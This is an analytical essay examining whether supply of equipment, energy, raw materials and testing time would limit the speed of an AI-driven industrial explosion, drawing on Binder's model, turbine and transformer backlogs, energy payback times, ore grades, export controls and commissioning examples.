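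Turbine makers also fear building too much. They expanded for an American boom around 2000, and then orders collapsed. Some of today's orders may fall through too. The Japanese investor SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge after revising its equipment purchases for data-centre projects, including one in Ohio that GE Vernova is due to supply, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*. Strazik says the Ohio project is going ahead. Of the 150 gigawatts he expects to have under contract by the end of 2027, about 90 would be firm orders and the rest mainly reservations.

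These expansion plans are therefore poor evidence of how fast the makers could grow if they were sure of demand, but they show that the industry will probably enter any industrial explosion with little spare capacity.

### Memory chips and machine tools

Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all of the world's DRAM, the main working memory in computers. They have shifted much of their production to the stacked memory that AI chips use, which needs more silicon per unit of storage. Large buyers purchase memory under contracts, so a shortage shows up more in higher prices and rationing than in longer quoted delivery times. All three companies are building or equipping new factories, but an advanced chip factory takes about three years to complete, so one started in late 2026 would add little supply before 2029.

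Waits for machine tools are much shorter than for turbines. Buyers can usually get standard lathes and milling machines within months, while large or specialised ones can take a year or more. But output would have to rise much further, since machinery's share of Binder's fastest-growing economy is sixteen times its present share.

In an encouraging wartime precedent, American machine-tool output rose more than sixfold by value between 1939 and 1942, doubling about every 13 months, although the industry began with spare capacity after the Depression. Production of the most accurate machines, such as the gear grinders that reducer factories need, would probably be the hardest to increase because few firms make them.

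### Is a long delivery time just a queue?

Binder leaves backlogs out of his growth rates. He attributes the waits of several years for turbines and transformers to the length of the queue, so he counts only the time needed to make each item. He uses three months for a power transformer.

A large backlog does not prove him right. Dividing a company's orders by its yearly output gives the average wait, but that wait could be spent in a queue or on manufacture. A shipyard that took five years to build each ship would have five years of orders on its books even if it started every order immediately.

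Changes in delivery times are more informative. According to Wood Mackenzie, the average wait for a gas turbine rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025. Turbines did not become much harder to make over that period, so nearly three years of the wait must be queueing, either at the turbine maker or at its suppliers. The wait for large transformers has doubled since 2021, which implies that about half of it is queueing. The true share is probably higher for both products, because some buyers were already queueing in 2021.

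Binder is also right that queues have little effect on steady growth. Like time spent on permits, time in a queue ties up no materials. Buyers do pay some of the price early, but the manufacturer can spend that money on new factories before it delivers. Reuters reports, for example, that GE Vernova has collected more than half the price of nearly 8 gigawatts of equipment for the Ohio site, although deliveries will not pick up until 2028 and 2029.

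In an economy that doubled every year, a customer facing a five-year queue for turbines would need to reserve 32 times as many as it was buying now. Building enough turbine factories to shorten the queue would be simpler, and an economy with the right mix of industries would already have them.

### Why shortages could still slow the first doubling

Today's economy does not have enough of those factories. Equipment makers mostly supply replacements and additions, so faster growth in the power system multiplies their sales. Chen Li reports official forecasts that US electricity consumption will grow by about 2 per cent in 2026. If power companies add equipment at that rate and also replace 3 per cent of it each year, they buy equipment equal to 5 per cent of what they have. To double the power system in four years, they would have to add 19 per cent a year and replace 3 per cent, so they would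 need more than four times as much new equipment almost at once.

How long the doubling takes then depends on how quickly the equipment makers can expand. With the same starting figures:

| Growth in equipment output | Time for the power system to double |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year, starting now | 4.1 years |
| Flat for two years, then doubles every year | 6.0 years |
| Rises by half at once through longer hours, stays level for two years, then doubles every year | 5.4 years |
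| Grows by 13 per cent a year | 12.6 years |

The two-year pause for building new factories is optimistic, since Hitachi Energy's will take about three. But AI could have persuaded manufacturers to expand before full automation arrived. Power companies could also buy equipment that is easier to make, such as small turbines or solar panels with batteries, and keep using old equipment until it wears out.

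Paying extra to jump the queue would help one buyer but not the country as a whole, because another buyer would wait longer. But if a government sent transformers to machine factories and steelworks before housing estates and shopping centres, the capital-goods industries could expand sooner, as they do in Binder's model.

### Parts that only one or two firms make

The worst shortages may be in product categories too small to appear separately in economic models. Binder's 71-industry tables group transformers with refrigerators and light bulbs, and even his 398-industry tables treat all power transformers as one product.

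Trench Group, a German maker of high-voltage components, is an example of what this hides. Most of the world's high-voltage direct-current lines, which carry power over long distances, use its parts. The Daily Upside's *GE Vernova Places High-Voltage, $9 Billion Bet on Energy Equipment* puts its revenue at $1.4 billion and its backlog at nearly $5 billion, about three and a half years of sales, with some orders booked for the 2030s. Its revenue equals less than 0.01 per cent of American GDP. The cost of expanding it tenfold would barely change Binder's growth rate, but a shortage of its parts could delay lines worth many times more.

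Small suppliers are usually cheap to expand, so the main danger is noticing them too late. Before a boom began, AI could search the parts lists of thousands of products for such suppliers. Engineers could often design around a scarce part or find a second supplier, though a new supplier would still have to prove to customers that its parts were reliable.

The Dutch company ASML would be much harder to duplicate. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and it sold 44 of them in 2024. ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for their mirrors.

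Whether this would slow an industrial explosion depends mainly on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder's central estimate is that eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers. At that rate, 10 million chips would be enough to replace the whole American workforce, and the industry already makes millions a year. If replacing a worker took a hundred times as much computing, 10 million chips would replace only 1.6 million people, and a shortage of lithography machines could limit automation long before a shortage of gearboxes did.

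## Do energy and raw materials set the pace?

Energy limits growth more than any other large industry does. In Binder's model, an automated economy that ran on solar power and batteries would take about a year and a half to double, while one that kept burning fossil fuels would take 11 months. There is enough ore in the ground for the first few doublings, and poorer ores would slow growth only slightly. Opening mines fast enough would be harder, and a shortage of copper could delay the first doubling.

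### Why energy is slow to expand

Machinery makes up only about 1 per cent of American output, so doubling it takes a small part of what the economy can build. But doubling the electricity supply means adding as much generating capacity as utilities have built up over decades. Electricity also needs unusually large amounts of capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that today's power system has about $7.60 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, whereas American manufacturing has about $2 for each dollar of value added.

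Power plants also gain little from longer hours, because by Binder's figures utilities already run the equivalent of 140 of the 168 hours in a week. Since every industry uses energy, none can grow faster than the energy supply for long. That is why utilities are the last of the main industries to double in his model of the transition, after about four years.

### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days.

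The energy payback time limits how fast the power supply can grow. If the payback time is T years, enlarging the supply at a rate of g per year uses a fraction gT of its output. That fraction can't exceed 1, so g can't exceed 1/T, and the doubling time is at least 0.69 × T.

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers an economy in which electricity from present-day solar panels has replaced all fossil fuels. The payback time for its electricity industry is about 1.6 years, so the economy could not double in less than 13 months even if everything except energy were free. He does the same calculation for other industries, such as how soon a steelworks produces the steel used to build and equip it. The payback time is about four weeks for machine tools, under three weeks for steel and ten days for computing. None of these industries would hold back growth much by itself.

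The whole solar-powered economy grows at 0.48 per year and doubles in 17 months. Three-quarters of its electricity would go into building and maintaining solar plants (0.48 multiplied by the payback time). If the economy doubled every four years instead, the share would be about a quarter.

With today's fossil fuels, the same calculation gives a growth rate of 1.15 per year, or a doubling time of seven months. If energy cost nothing, the rate would rise only to about 1.5, a doubling time of five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. These rates are higher than most of Binder's other rates because he excludes the capital that exists only for human workers.

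The 1.6-year figure may be somewhat too long. Studies that add up the energy in each material and process find payback times of around a year for present-day power sources, which would lower the minimum doubling time to about eight months. These studies can miss distant suppliers. Input-output tables include those suppliers but rely on industry averages. Many published payback times are shorter still because they credit a solar panel with all the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, a saving that doesn't exist in an economy without fossil fuels.

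### How fast the economy could grow on each energy source

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates for several energy sources. It assumes that plants run around the clock, robots and computing are at their central cost estimates, and new plants start work at once. With today's mostly fossil-fuel energy mix, the economy grows at 0.79 per year and doubles in 11 months. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, the rate would fall to 0.58 per year and doubling would take 14 months.

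The table shows what happens if a single source supplies all the electricity and electricity replaces all fossil fuels. The costs are moderate projections from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

| Source | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.68 (12 months) | 0.74 (11 months) |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 (22 months) | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.49 (17 months) |
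| Wind | 0.57 (15 months) | 0.65 (13 months) | 0.67 (12 months) |
| Nuclear | 0.48 (17 months) | 0.50 (17 months) | 0.51 (16 months) |

Several of these figures are probably too high. The calculation assumes that factories never close, but solar panels without storage can't run them at night. Four-hour batteries would not last until morning, so a solar economy would need more storage, long power lines, another source at night, or factories that stop after dark. Binder leaves out transmission and backup. A mixture of solar, wind and some gas would need less storage than solar alone, so the single-source cases are somewhat artificial.

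He also assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, so electricity demand rises by only 42 per cent. That ratio is reasonable for vehicles, since electric motors waste far less energy than engines, but it is too favourable for heavy industry. Making a tonne of steel from ore takes about 5 megawatt-hours of coal, or about 3.5 megawatt-hours of electricity if hydrogen is used instead, a ratio closer to 1.5 to 1. Steel matters far more in a fast-growing economy than it does now.

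Nuclear power does slightly better than solar with batteries at 2030 costs, but the table leaves out construction time. Reactors take years longer to build than solar farms, so solar would probably do better if that time were included.

The choice of energy source also affects Binder's main estimate, in which the economy doubles in 1.2 years (about 14 months) after allowing for poorer ores and construction time. Binder doubles the capital needed for mining and for oil and gas extraction, and intends this to cover the switch to renewable power too. But this lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.70, while solar with batteries lowers it to 0.45. An average construction lag of about 0.3 years roughly reproduces his main estimate. With the same lag, solar with batteries would give a doubling time of 21 months at 2030 costs and 25 months at 2023 costs.

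Binder reaches a similar conclusion in his article for general readers, where he puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one. A doubling time of about one year therefore requires continued use of fossil fuels, much cheaper storage or faster production methods. His four-year estimate for the first doubling also assumes present methods, and an economy powered only by solar and batteries would probably take longer.

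### How fast the energy supply is growing now

The world added over 600 gigawatts of solar panels in 2025, bringing the total to around 2,800 gigawatts, according to the International Energy Agency's yearly survey, *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). That is growth of 27 per cent, a rate at which capacity doubles every three years. Solar panels generated around 2,800 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2022, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

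Solar growth may now slow. pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025* cites a forecast by the industry association SolarPower Europe that annual installations will fall by 8 per cent in 2026. This would be the first drop in over two decades, and would result mainly from policy changes in China. Total capacity would still grow by about a fifth.

Batteries are growing faster. The world added 108 gigawatts of battery storage in 2025, according to the same IEA review, bringing total capacity to eleven times its 2021 level. Capacity therefore doubled about every 14 months, close to the pace a one-year industrial doubling would need. But batteries started from very little, and most projects can supply their full power for only about two hours. At two hours each, the batteries added in 2025 could together supply the world's electricity for about four minutes.

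Total generating capacity grows much more slowly. Renewable capacity reached 5,149 gigawatts in 2025, or 49.4 per cent of the total, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable capacity highlights* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Global renewable capacity sees record growth* reports that renewables made up 85.6 per cent of that year's expansion. These figures imply that total capacity grew by 8.4 per cent, a rate that would double it in about eight and a half years.

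Even this overstates the growth in energy, because the average solar panel produces only about 13 per cent of what it would if the sun always shone at full strength. Electricity consumption is the best measure for comparison with Binder's model. It rose by 3 per cent in 2025, and the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts growth of 3.6 per cent in 2026 and 3.8 per cent in 2027. At those rates, consumption would double in about 19 years.

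| World total | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|
| Battery capacity | 14 months |
| Solar capacity | 3 years |
| All generating capacity | 8½ years |
| Electricity consumption | 19 years |

Utilities build new capacity partly in response to demand, so supply might be able to grow faster than it does today. But doubling the world's electricity supply in four years would require new plants to add an average of 7,150 terawatt-hours each year, about twelve times what solar added in 2025. If solar output kept growing at 27 per cent a year, solar alone would take ten years to provide that much extra electricity.

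China is much better placed than other countries to expand quickly. It added nearly 500 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, ten times as much as the United States, where additions fell by 10 per cent. Shortages of turbines and transformers would make it harder for the United States to catch up by building gas plants.

### Is the limit physical?

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for 25 years. The layer that absorbs sunlight can be less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Most of the rest is glass, metal and plastic that protect it.

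Binder sketches a solar panel that would last one year, made of plastic film that machines would unroll over the ground. The film would carry two thin layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light strongly. With overnight storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. With the factories and the delays in building them included, the power supply could double in about 16 days, or in roughly a month if the factories needed as much capital as today's.

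Nobody has built such a system. Binder worked out the design with help from Claude. One of the battery catalysts would have to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The design is therefore irrelevant to a first doubling with present technology, but it is decent evidence that energy is slow to expand because of how engineers now build power systems, not because of physics.

### Why poorer ores need more capital

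Mining companies generally work the richest accessible deposits first. Copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent now, so producing a tonne of copper means digging up, hauling, crushing and milling 200 tonnes of rock instead of 50.

Poorer ore does not make smelting harder in the same way as mining and milling, because mills first turn the ore into a concentrate. For copper, the concentrate is typically about 30 per cent metal, however poor the ore. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore assumes that only the capital needed for mining and milling rises, in inverse proportion to the ore's metal content. This is a compromise between two studies. One found that energy use across the whole supply chain rises more slowly than this inverse proportion, and the other found that energy use in mining and milling alone rises faster, because poor ores need finer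 grinding.

The table shows how many times as much extraction capital each tonne of metal or unit of fuel would need in a larger world economy.

| Material | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Rare earths (dysprosium) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Natural gas | 1.3 | about 2 | 3–4 |
| Oil | about 2 | not possible | not possible |

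Iron is the most important metal for industrial growth and poses the smallest supply problem, because even poor iron ore is about 30 per cent iron. Nickel has unusually few rich deposits. Rare earth metals occur together in fixed proportions, so mining more dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, means digging up 50 to 100 times its mass in other material. Magnets without rare earths are available, but the common ferrite type stores only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

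Copper is the bulk metal most likely to run short. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's capital with present methods would take about 800 million tonnes more. Known reserves are 980 million tonnes. A tenfold expansion would take another 7.2 billion tonnes, more than the 5 to 6 billion that geologists think exist in usable deposits, including undiscovered ones. At concentrations below about 0.1 per cent, copper atoms are mostly locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Industry would switch to aluminium long before it had to mine such rock. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

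These increases barely affect growth because mining is a small part of the economy. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 per year over the first several doublings, adding a week or two to the doubling time.

Oil is different because people burn most of it. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including oil for transport and other everyday uses during the expansion. A fivefold expansion would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, so it would have to rely mostly on alternatives to oil. Gas would last longer, since the world has used only 16 per cent of what it could recover. Coal could last through many doublings, but burning it would do terrible damage to the climate.

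### How fast could mines open?

Mining companies may not be able to extract metal fast enough, even if there is enough in the ground. The 800 million tonnes of copper needed to double the world's capital equal 35 years of production at today's rate. To supply that much in four years, mines would have to average almost nine times today's output. A first doubling of industry and energy would need less copper because it would not require twice as many houses, cars and refrigerators. But supplying even half the amount in four years would take more than four times today's output.

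The world produces about 100 million barrels of oil a day, so 700 to 1,000 billion barrels equal 19 to 27 years of production. Costs start to rise steeply above 110 million barrels a day, only 10% more than now. Production would therefore limit a very fast first doubling well before reserves ran out, unless industry had already switched much of its transport and machinery to electricity.

New mines take years to open, but companies could increase supply faster by enlarging existing mines, extracting metal from old waste heaps and mining known deposits they had considered too expensive. AI could also shorten exploration by analysing geological data, though drilling would still be necessary.

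Delays in opening mines matter much less once growth is steady. In an economy growing at 0.75 per year, output rises twentyfold in four years. Tying up capital in a mine for four years before it produces anything therefore slows growth about as much as building a mine that starts at once but needs twenty times as much capital. If all copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed twenty times as much capital, Binder's growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. But the effect is this small only if companies start each mine years before they need the metal, which few would have done before the first doubling.

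Unfinished rules, rather than a lack of equipment, are delaying mining at some deposits. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a region of the Pacific seabed, holds an estimated 270 million tonnes of nickel in lumps on the sea floor, about twice the world's reserves on land. Nobody had mined it commercially by 2025, and the International Seabed Authority had not finished its mining rules.

### Export controls

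A country can also run short of a metal that is plentiful elsewhere. Binder's model leaves out such shortages because it treats the United States as a closed economy.

Rare earths are the clearest example. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply, and most dysprosium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. In April 2025, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, and for magnets that contain them. Within two months, some foreign car plants had stopped production for lack of parts. China announced much wider controls that October. After talks with the United States, it suspended them until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licence requirement.

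Other countries restrict exports too. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 to attract smelters, and now produces about 60 per cent of the world's nickel. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, the largest cobalt producer, stopped exporting cobalt in February 2025, then replaced the ban in October with quotas that run through 2027. Cobalt is easier to avoid, because the lithium iron phosphate batteries that now dominate power storage contain none.

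War can also disrupt fuel supplies. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports that the war in the Middle East disrupted natural gas markets and raised the cost of electricity in many regions. The estimate of an 11-month doubling time with fossil fuels assumes a steady supply of fuel.

Controls would probably become stricter if governments thought industrial growth would determine which countries were militarily stronger. They would hurt importers most during the first doubling, before those countries could build their own mines and refineries. A government can stockpile several years' supply of dysprosium because industry uses so little of it. Copper and oil are much harder to stockpile on that scale, since the world uses more than 20 million tonnes of copper and 36 billion barrels of oil a year.

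## How long does it take to show that new plants and machines work?

A copy of a proven plant usually needs between several months and about a year of commissioning, the testing and adjustment that bring a finished plant to its intended output and quality. A plant with a new process or product can take years. By testing many machines at once, companies can show within days that random breakdowns are rare, but wear that develops over years is much harder to test for. If the stock of machines doubled every year, most of them would be too young to show this wear when the first ones failed from it.

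### Commissioning a finished plant

TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona chip factory in 2021 (Mint, *‘No more wafers’*). The first chipmaking machines arrived in 2022 (The Korea Times, *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push*, 2026), but volume production began only in late 2024. In 2023 TSMC blamed delays on a shortage of workers who knew how to install such equipment, and brought in technicians from Taiwan.

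Machines are due to arrive at TSMC's second Arizona factory in the last quarter of 2026 (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). TSMC's chairman expects volume production from the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of plan (聯合新聞網, *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*). If TSMC keeps to that schedule, installation and testing will take a year at most, about half as long as at the first factory.

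Start-up time fell by a similar amount between the third and fourth reactors at Vogtle. Before loading fuel, operators bring a reactor to its working temperature and pressure, a step called hot functional testing. The third reactor took 27 months to go from the start of those tests, in April 2021, to commercial service, partly because workers had to redo electrical cabling. Experience helped a great deal, but the fourth reactor still took 13 months, even though it had the same design and was on the same site.

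In the third part of his series, Binder adds commissioning time for 19 of his 398 industries, mainly in metals, mining, refining, chemicals, cement, chips, aircraft and electric power. He assumes that AI and robots could cut this time to about a third. The physical waits he keeps mostly take days or weeks, so they hardly affect a doubling time of a year. For example, a new furnace lining has to dry slowly because trapped water would turn to steam and crack it. Improving a chip factory's yield, however, takes much longer.

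A cut to a third is somewhat larger than TSMC or Vogtle achieved, but robot crews could work day and night. The assumption that the other 379 industries need no commissioning time is less plausible.

### Bringing a new product up to full output

Tesla started making its Model 3 car in July 2017 and aimed to make 5,000 a week by the end of that year. It reached that rate six months late, at the end of June 2018. The worst delays were on an automated line for battery modules in Nevada, part of which Tesla had to redesign. Elon Musk said in April 2018 that excessive automation had been a mistake, and Tesla put people back on some jobs. A fully automated industry could not do that, though by assumption its robots would be far more adaptable than Tesla's.

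The Swedish company Northvolt fared worse. Its battery plant in Skellefteå made its first cell in December 2021, but in 2023 it still produced a tiny fraction of its planned 16 gigawatt-hours a year. Northvolt struggled with unfamiliar equipment, inexperienced staff and a lot of scrap. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in June 2024, and Northvolt went bankrupt in March 2025.

Yield is the share of a factory's output that is good enough to sell. *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Intel began volume production with its 18A chipmaking process in the second half of 2025 and that yield reached 70 per cent in November 2026. Yield had been rising by about 7 per cent a month, according to TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly*. If each month's yield was 7 per cent higher than the last, yield would double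 in about ten months.

If defects fall at random on a wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its chips, the share of chips without any is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90 per cent of chips with an area of one square centimetre are free of defects, but only 45 per cent of large AI chips with an area of eight.

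TechSpot cites an analyst's note from July 2026 that put 18A at about 0.1 defects per square centimetre. The main die of Intel's first 18A laptop processor is a little larger than one square centimetre, so random defects alone would leave a yield near 90 per cent, not 70. Either the analyst was too optimistic or other problems were ruining many chips. DonanımHaber's *Intel'in 18A üretim sürecinde kritik sorun çözüldü* interprets the same analyst's findings more cautiously, saying that Intel had made yield consistent from wafer to wafer but had not necessarily reached its target. Packaging, variation within each wafer and reliability tests also affect the final figure.

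Yield improves slowly partly because a wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced factory. Engineers can try many changes at once and inspect unfinished wafers, but an experiment that depends on the final result of the previous one has to wait three months for that result. Binder assumes that production could take a third as long. That would allow twelve experiments in sequence each year instead of four.

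The pace also varies between processes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*, Intel's finance chief says defects in its next process, 14A, are falling faster than in any process since 22nm, which entered production around 2011. Even so, Intel plans trial production for outside customers in 2028 and volume production in 2029.

If a plant's yield rises steadily from half its target to the full target over a year, the plant loses three months of full output, which slows growth about as much as opening three months later. If this happened at every plant, an industrial base that has a half-year construction lag and would otherwise double every 14 months would double about every 15.5 months.

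### Approving parts and certifying safety

Before a manufacturer uses a new supplier's part, it has to qualify the part, which means checking that the part works in its product and that the supplier can make it consistently. Samsung finished developing a 12-layer version of its HBM3E memory for AI chips in February 2024. That May, Reuters reported that Samsung's memory was failing Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption, which Samsung disputed. The 12-layer version reportedly passed in September 2025, 19 months after Samsung finished developing it. Nvidia badly wanted more memory and Samsung had plenty of money, so neither weak demand nor a lack of funds explains the delay.

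An industrial base that doubled every year would need many new suppliers, and similar problems could delay some of them. Existing suppliers that opened identical factories would face less delay, because customers would only have to check that the new factory made the same part.

Safety certification covers failures that may be very rare but could kill people, and an outside regulator usually grants it. The American company NuScale applied for approval of a small nuclear reactor at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023. The regulator had to assess an unfamiliar design that cools itself without pumps or operators. Late in the review, NuScale also changed the design because of a concern about boron, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Approval of a more powerful version took less than two years, from July 2023 to May 2025, because the regulator could build on its earlier work.

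### How much testing shows that a machine is reliable?

Suppose that a type of machine breaks down at random, on average once every M hours. The chance of seeing no failure in T machine-hours is e^(−T/M). To be 90 per cent confident that the machines meet a target, a company has to test them for long enough that machines just below the target would have only a 10 per cent chance of passing. That takes

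T = M × ln 10 = 2.3 × M

Testing a machine against a target of 10,000 hours between failures takes about 23,000 machine-hours. One machine would need more than two and a half years to run that long, but 100 machines running at once would need 230 hours, or just under ten days.

This test is strict, because even machines that exactly meet the target fail it nine times out of ten. Machines must average about 219,000 hours between failures to have a 90 per cent chance of passing. A company can make the test less strict by allowing one failure and extending it to 39,000 machine-hours.

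Thomas Brown, an engineering director at the contract manufacturer Jabil, says in *The 2 a.m. problem* (Buntz, 2026) that making a robot work 80 per cent of the time is straightforward, but 99.9 per cent is far harder. Showing an 80 per cent success rate with 90 per cent confidence takes 11 attempts without a failure, while showing 99.9 per cent takes about 2,300. Xiaomi's humanoid took 76 seconds to load a nut, and at that speed 2,300 attempts would take only two days. Finding and fixing the causes of rare failures is the slow part, since each fix means starting the test again.

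This method soon becomes impractical for serious accidents. To show that a machine causes a fatal accident less than once in 100 million hours, a company would have to run 26,000 machines for a year without a fatal accident. Engineers therefore test individual parts and calculate how likely it is that several safeguards will fail together. If they overlook a single event that could disable all the safeguards, they will greatly underestimate the risk.

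### Testing for wear

A ten-day test of 100 machines also doesn't show how reliable they will be when they are two years old. The formula assumes that an old machine is no more likely to fail than a new one, which is wrong for bearings, seals, batteries and most other things that wear out.

Engineers speed up ageing by making conditions harsher. For many chemical processes, raising the absolute temperature from T₁ to T₂ speeds up ageing by a factor of

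e^((E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

where k is Boltzmann's constant and E, the activation energy, measures how strongly the process depends on heat. With E at 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for chips, 1,000 hours at 125°C is equivalent to almost nine years at 55°C. If E is really 0.5, the same test covers only about two and a half years. Engineers can also overload mechanical parts. Doubling the load on a ball bearing typically cuts its life to an eighth.

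These tests work well only if the harsher conditions cause the same kind of damage as normal use. Around 2010, manufacturers sold large numbers of solar panels with polyamide back sheets that had passed the standard tests. Many of the sheets cracked within about five years outdoors. The tests had mostly applied heat, moisture and ultraviolet light separately, while weather combines them.

Even a good test of a design can miss a mistake in production. In July 2023 RTX, which owns the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, revealed that some turbine discs made between late 2015 and 2021 contained contaminated metal powder and could crack early. The engine's design had already passed its certification tests. RTX expected an average of about 350 aircraft to be grounded at any one time from 2024 to 2026 while mechanics inspected engines and replaced parts.

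### Faults in a fast-growing stock

A fault of this kind would affect far more machines in an industrial explosion. If a stock of machines doubles every d years and owners retire none, the share younger than a years is 1 − 2^(−a/d). The table shows this share for three growth rates. If the fault came from a new design and took a years to appear, the same share of machines would have it.

| Age at which the fault appears | Stock doubles every year | Every 4 years | Every 20 years |
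|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29% | 8% | 2% |
| 18 months | 65% | 23% | 5% |
| 3 years | 88% | 41% | 10% |

If the stock of machines doubled every year, a fault that appeared after 18 months would by then be in 65 per cent of them. If engineers needed another six months to correct it, factories would go on making faulty machines and the share would rise to 75 per cent.

If a fault affected 65 per cent of the machines and mechanics could repair each one for a tenth of its price, the repairs would cost 6.5 per cent of the stock's value, or about five weeks of growth. If owners had to scrap every affected machine, they would be left with 35 per cent of the stock, which is what they had 18 months earlier.

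However, testing the new design for 18 months before building any would delay growth by 18 months, even if the design had no fault. So if manufacturers had nothing else to build, and a failure harmed only the machine, the full test would not be worth the wait. Manufacturers that had an older design could keep building it during the test and lose only the benefit of the new one.

This calculation gives companies and governments in a race a strong reason to skip long tests, but it leaves out damage to people and to other industries. If most new transformers failed at once, factories would stand idle even though their own machines still worked. Buying several different designs would reduce that risk without delaying anything, but would lose some of the savings from mass-producing one design.

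If the stock of plants and machines doubled every year, only about 0.1 per cent of it would be more than ten years old, so wear that appears after ten years would hardly matter for growth. The dangerous faults are those that appear within the first few years of use but too late for the tests to find.

### What can simulation, sensors and AI shorten?

AI can shorten software testing a great deal. Jabil tests payment devices with groups of robots, which run many tests on real devices in parallel when an engineer changes the code. Adding test stations can shorten the process because a software fault usually appears as soon as a test triggers it. The software that controls factory robots could go through similar tests, and simulation could add millions of situations that would be expensive or dangerous to set up.

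The gains reported for factories are smaller or less direct. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* estimates that AI scheduling of construction could bring a chip factory into production two months sooner, about 5 per cent of a three-year project. IIoT World's *From Sensor to Decision* reports that the chemical company Albemarle can now set up a machine-learning model for 20 to 30 pieces of equipment in under an hour, instead of three to four weeks. But Albemarle first spent three to six months at each site organising its data. In a new plant, engineers could organise the data during construction.

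*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* suggests that AI could do engineering work in a chip factory 100 to 1,000 times faster, but that the factory would still have to process real wafers to find defects. If a round of improvement now takes 12 weeks of processing and two weeks of analysis, instant analysis would shorten it by only a seventh. AI could save more time by choosing better experiments, so that engineers need fewer rounds.

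Simulation is least useful for faults nobody has thought of. A computer model of a turbine disc can predict how a crack will grow from a particle of known size, but not whether a supplier's powder contains such particles. Sensors are more promising because they measure the actual machines. If the stock of machines doubled every year and engineers used vibration readings from the oldest ones to find a fault after 12 months instead of 18, the share of machines affected would fall from 65 to 50 per cent.

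Manufacturers can also run a few machines much harder than their customers do. If customers use a machine for 40 hours a week, a test machine running nonstop gets about four years of use in one year. In an industrial explosion, however, most machines would already be running nearly all the time, so this cheap, realistic test would give little warning of failures.

### Does copying a proven plant avoid the tests?

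Copying an existing plant avoids much of the work. The buyer needs no new design approval and can order from suppliers that have already qualified. Intel has long had a policy, called Copy Exactly, of reproducing the original factory's equipment and settings in new ones. Yield can also be good from the start. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that early yields at TSMC's first Arizona factory were about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. But every copy still needs installation and commissioning, which took about two years at the Arizona factory.

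Binder bases his estimate of about one year on the production methods of 2017, so most of the processes it depends on are already known to work. The main difference is that robots would operate them. Brown warns that small changes to a product or production line can make today's automation useless until engineers redevelop it. More flexible robots should reduce that problem, and once they can run one plant reliably, an identical plant could use the same software.

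The faster estimates depend on changes that would need more testing:

| Change | What experience already covers | What would need new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Running plants around the clock | Many steelworks and chemical plants | Wear on machines built for shorter hours |
| Removing cabs and other provisions for people | Most of the working parts | Redesigned vehicles and machines |
| Using American methods from 1947 to 1987 | The processes themselves | Robot operation, new suppliers and present safety standards |
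| Building cheaper, shorter-lived equipment | Very little | Durability of each redesigned machine |

Durability would be the hardest thing to test. A machine designed to last three years takes three years to test fully in normal use, and an industry that doubled every nine months would grow sixteenfold in that time. Manufacturers would have to rely on accelerated tests and accept that some designs would fail early. This makes Binder's estimates of four or five months, which factor in cheaper equipment, less plausible for the first few doublings than his estimates of seven to nine months.

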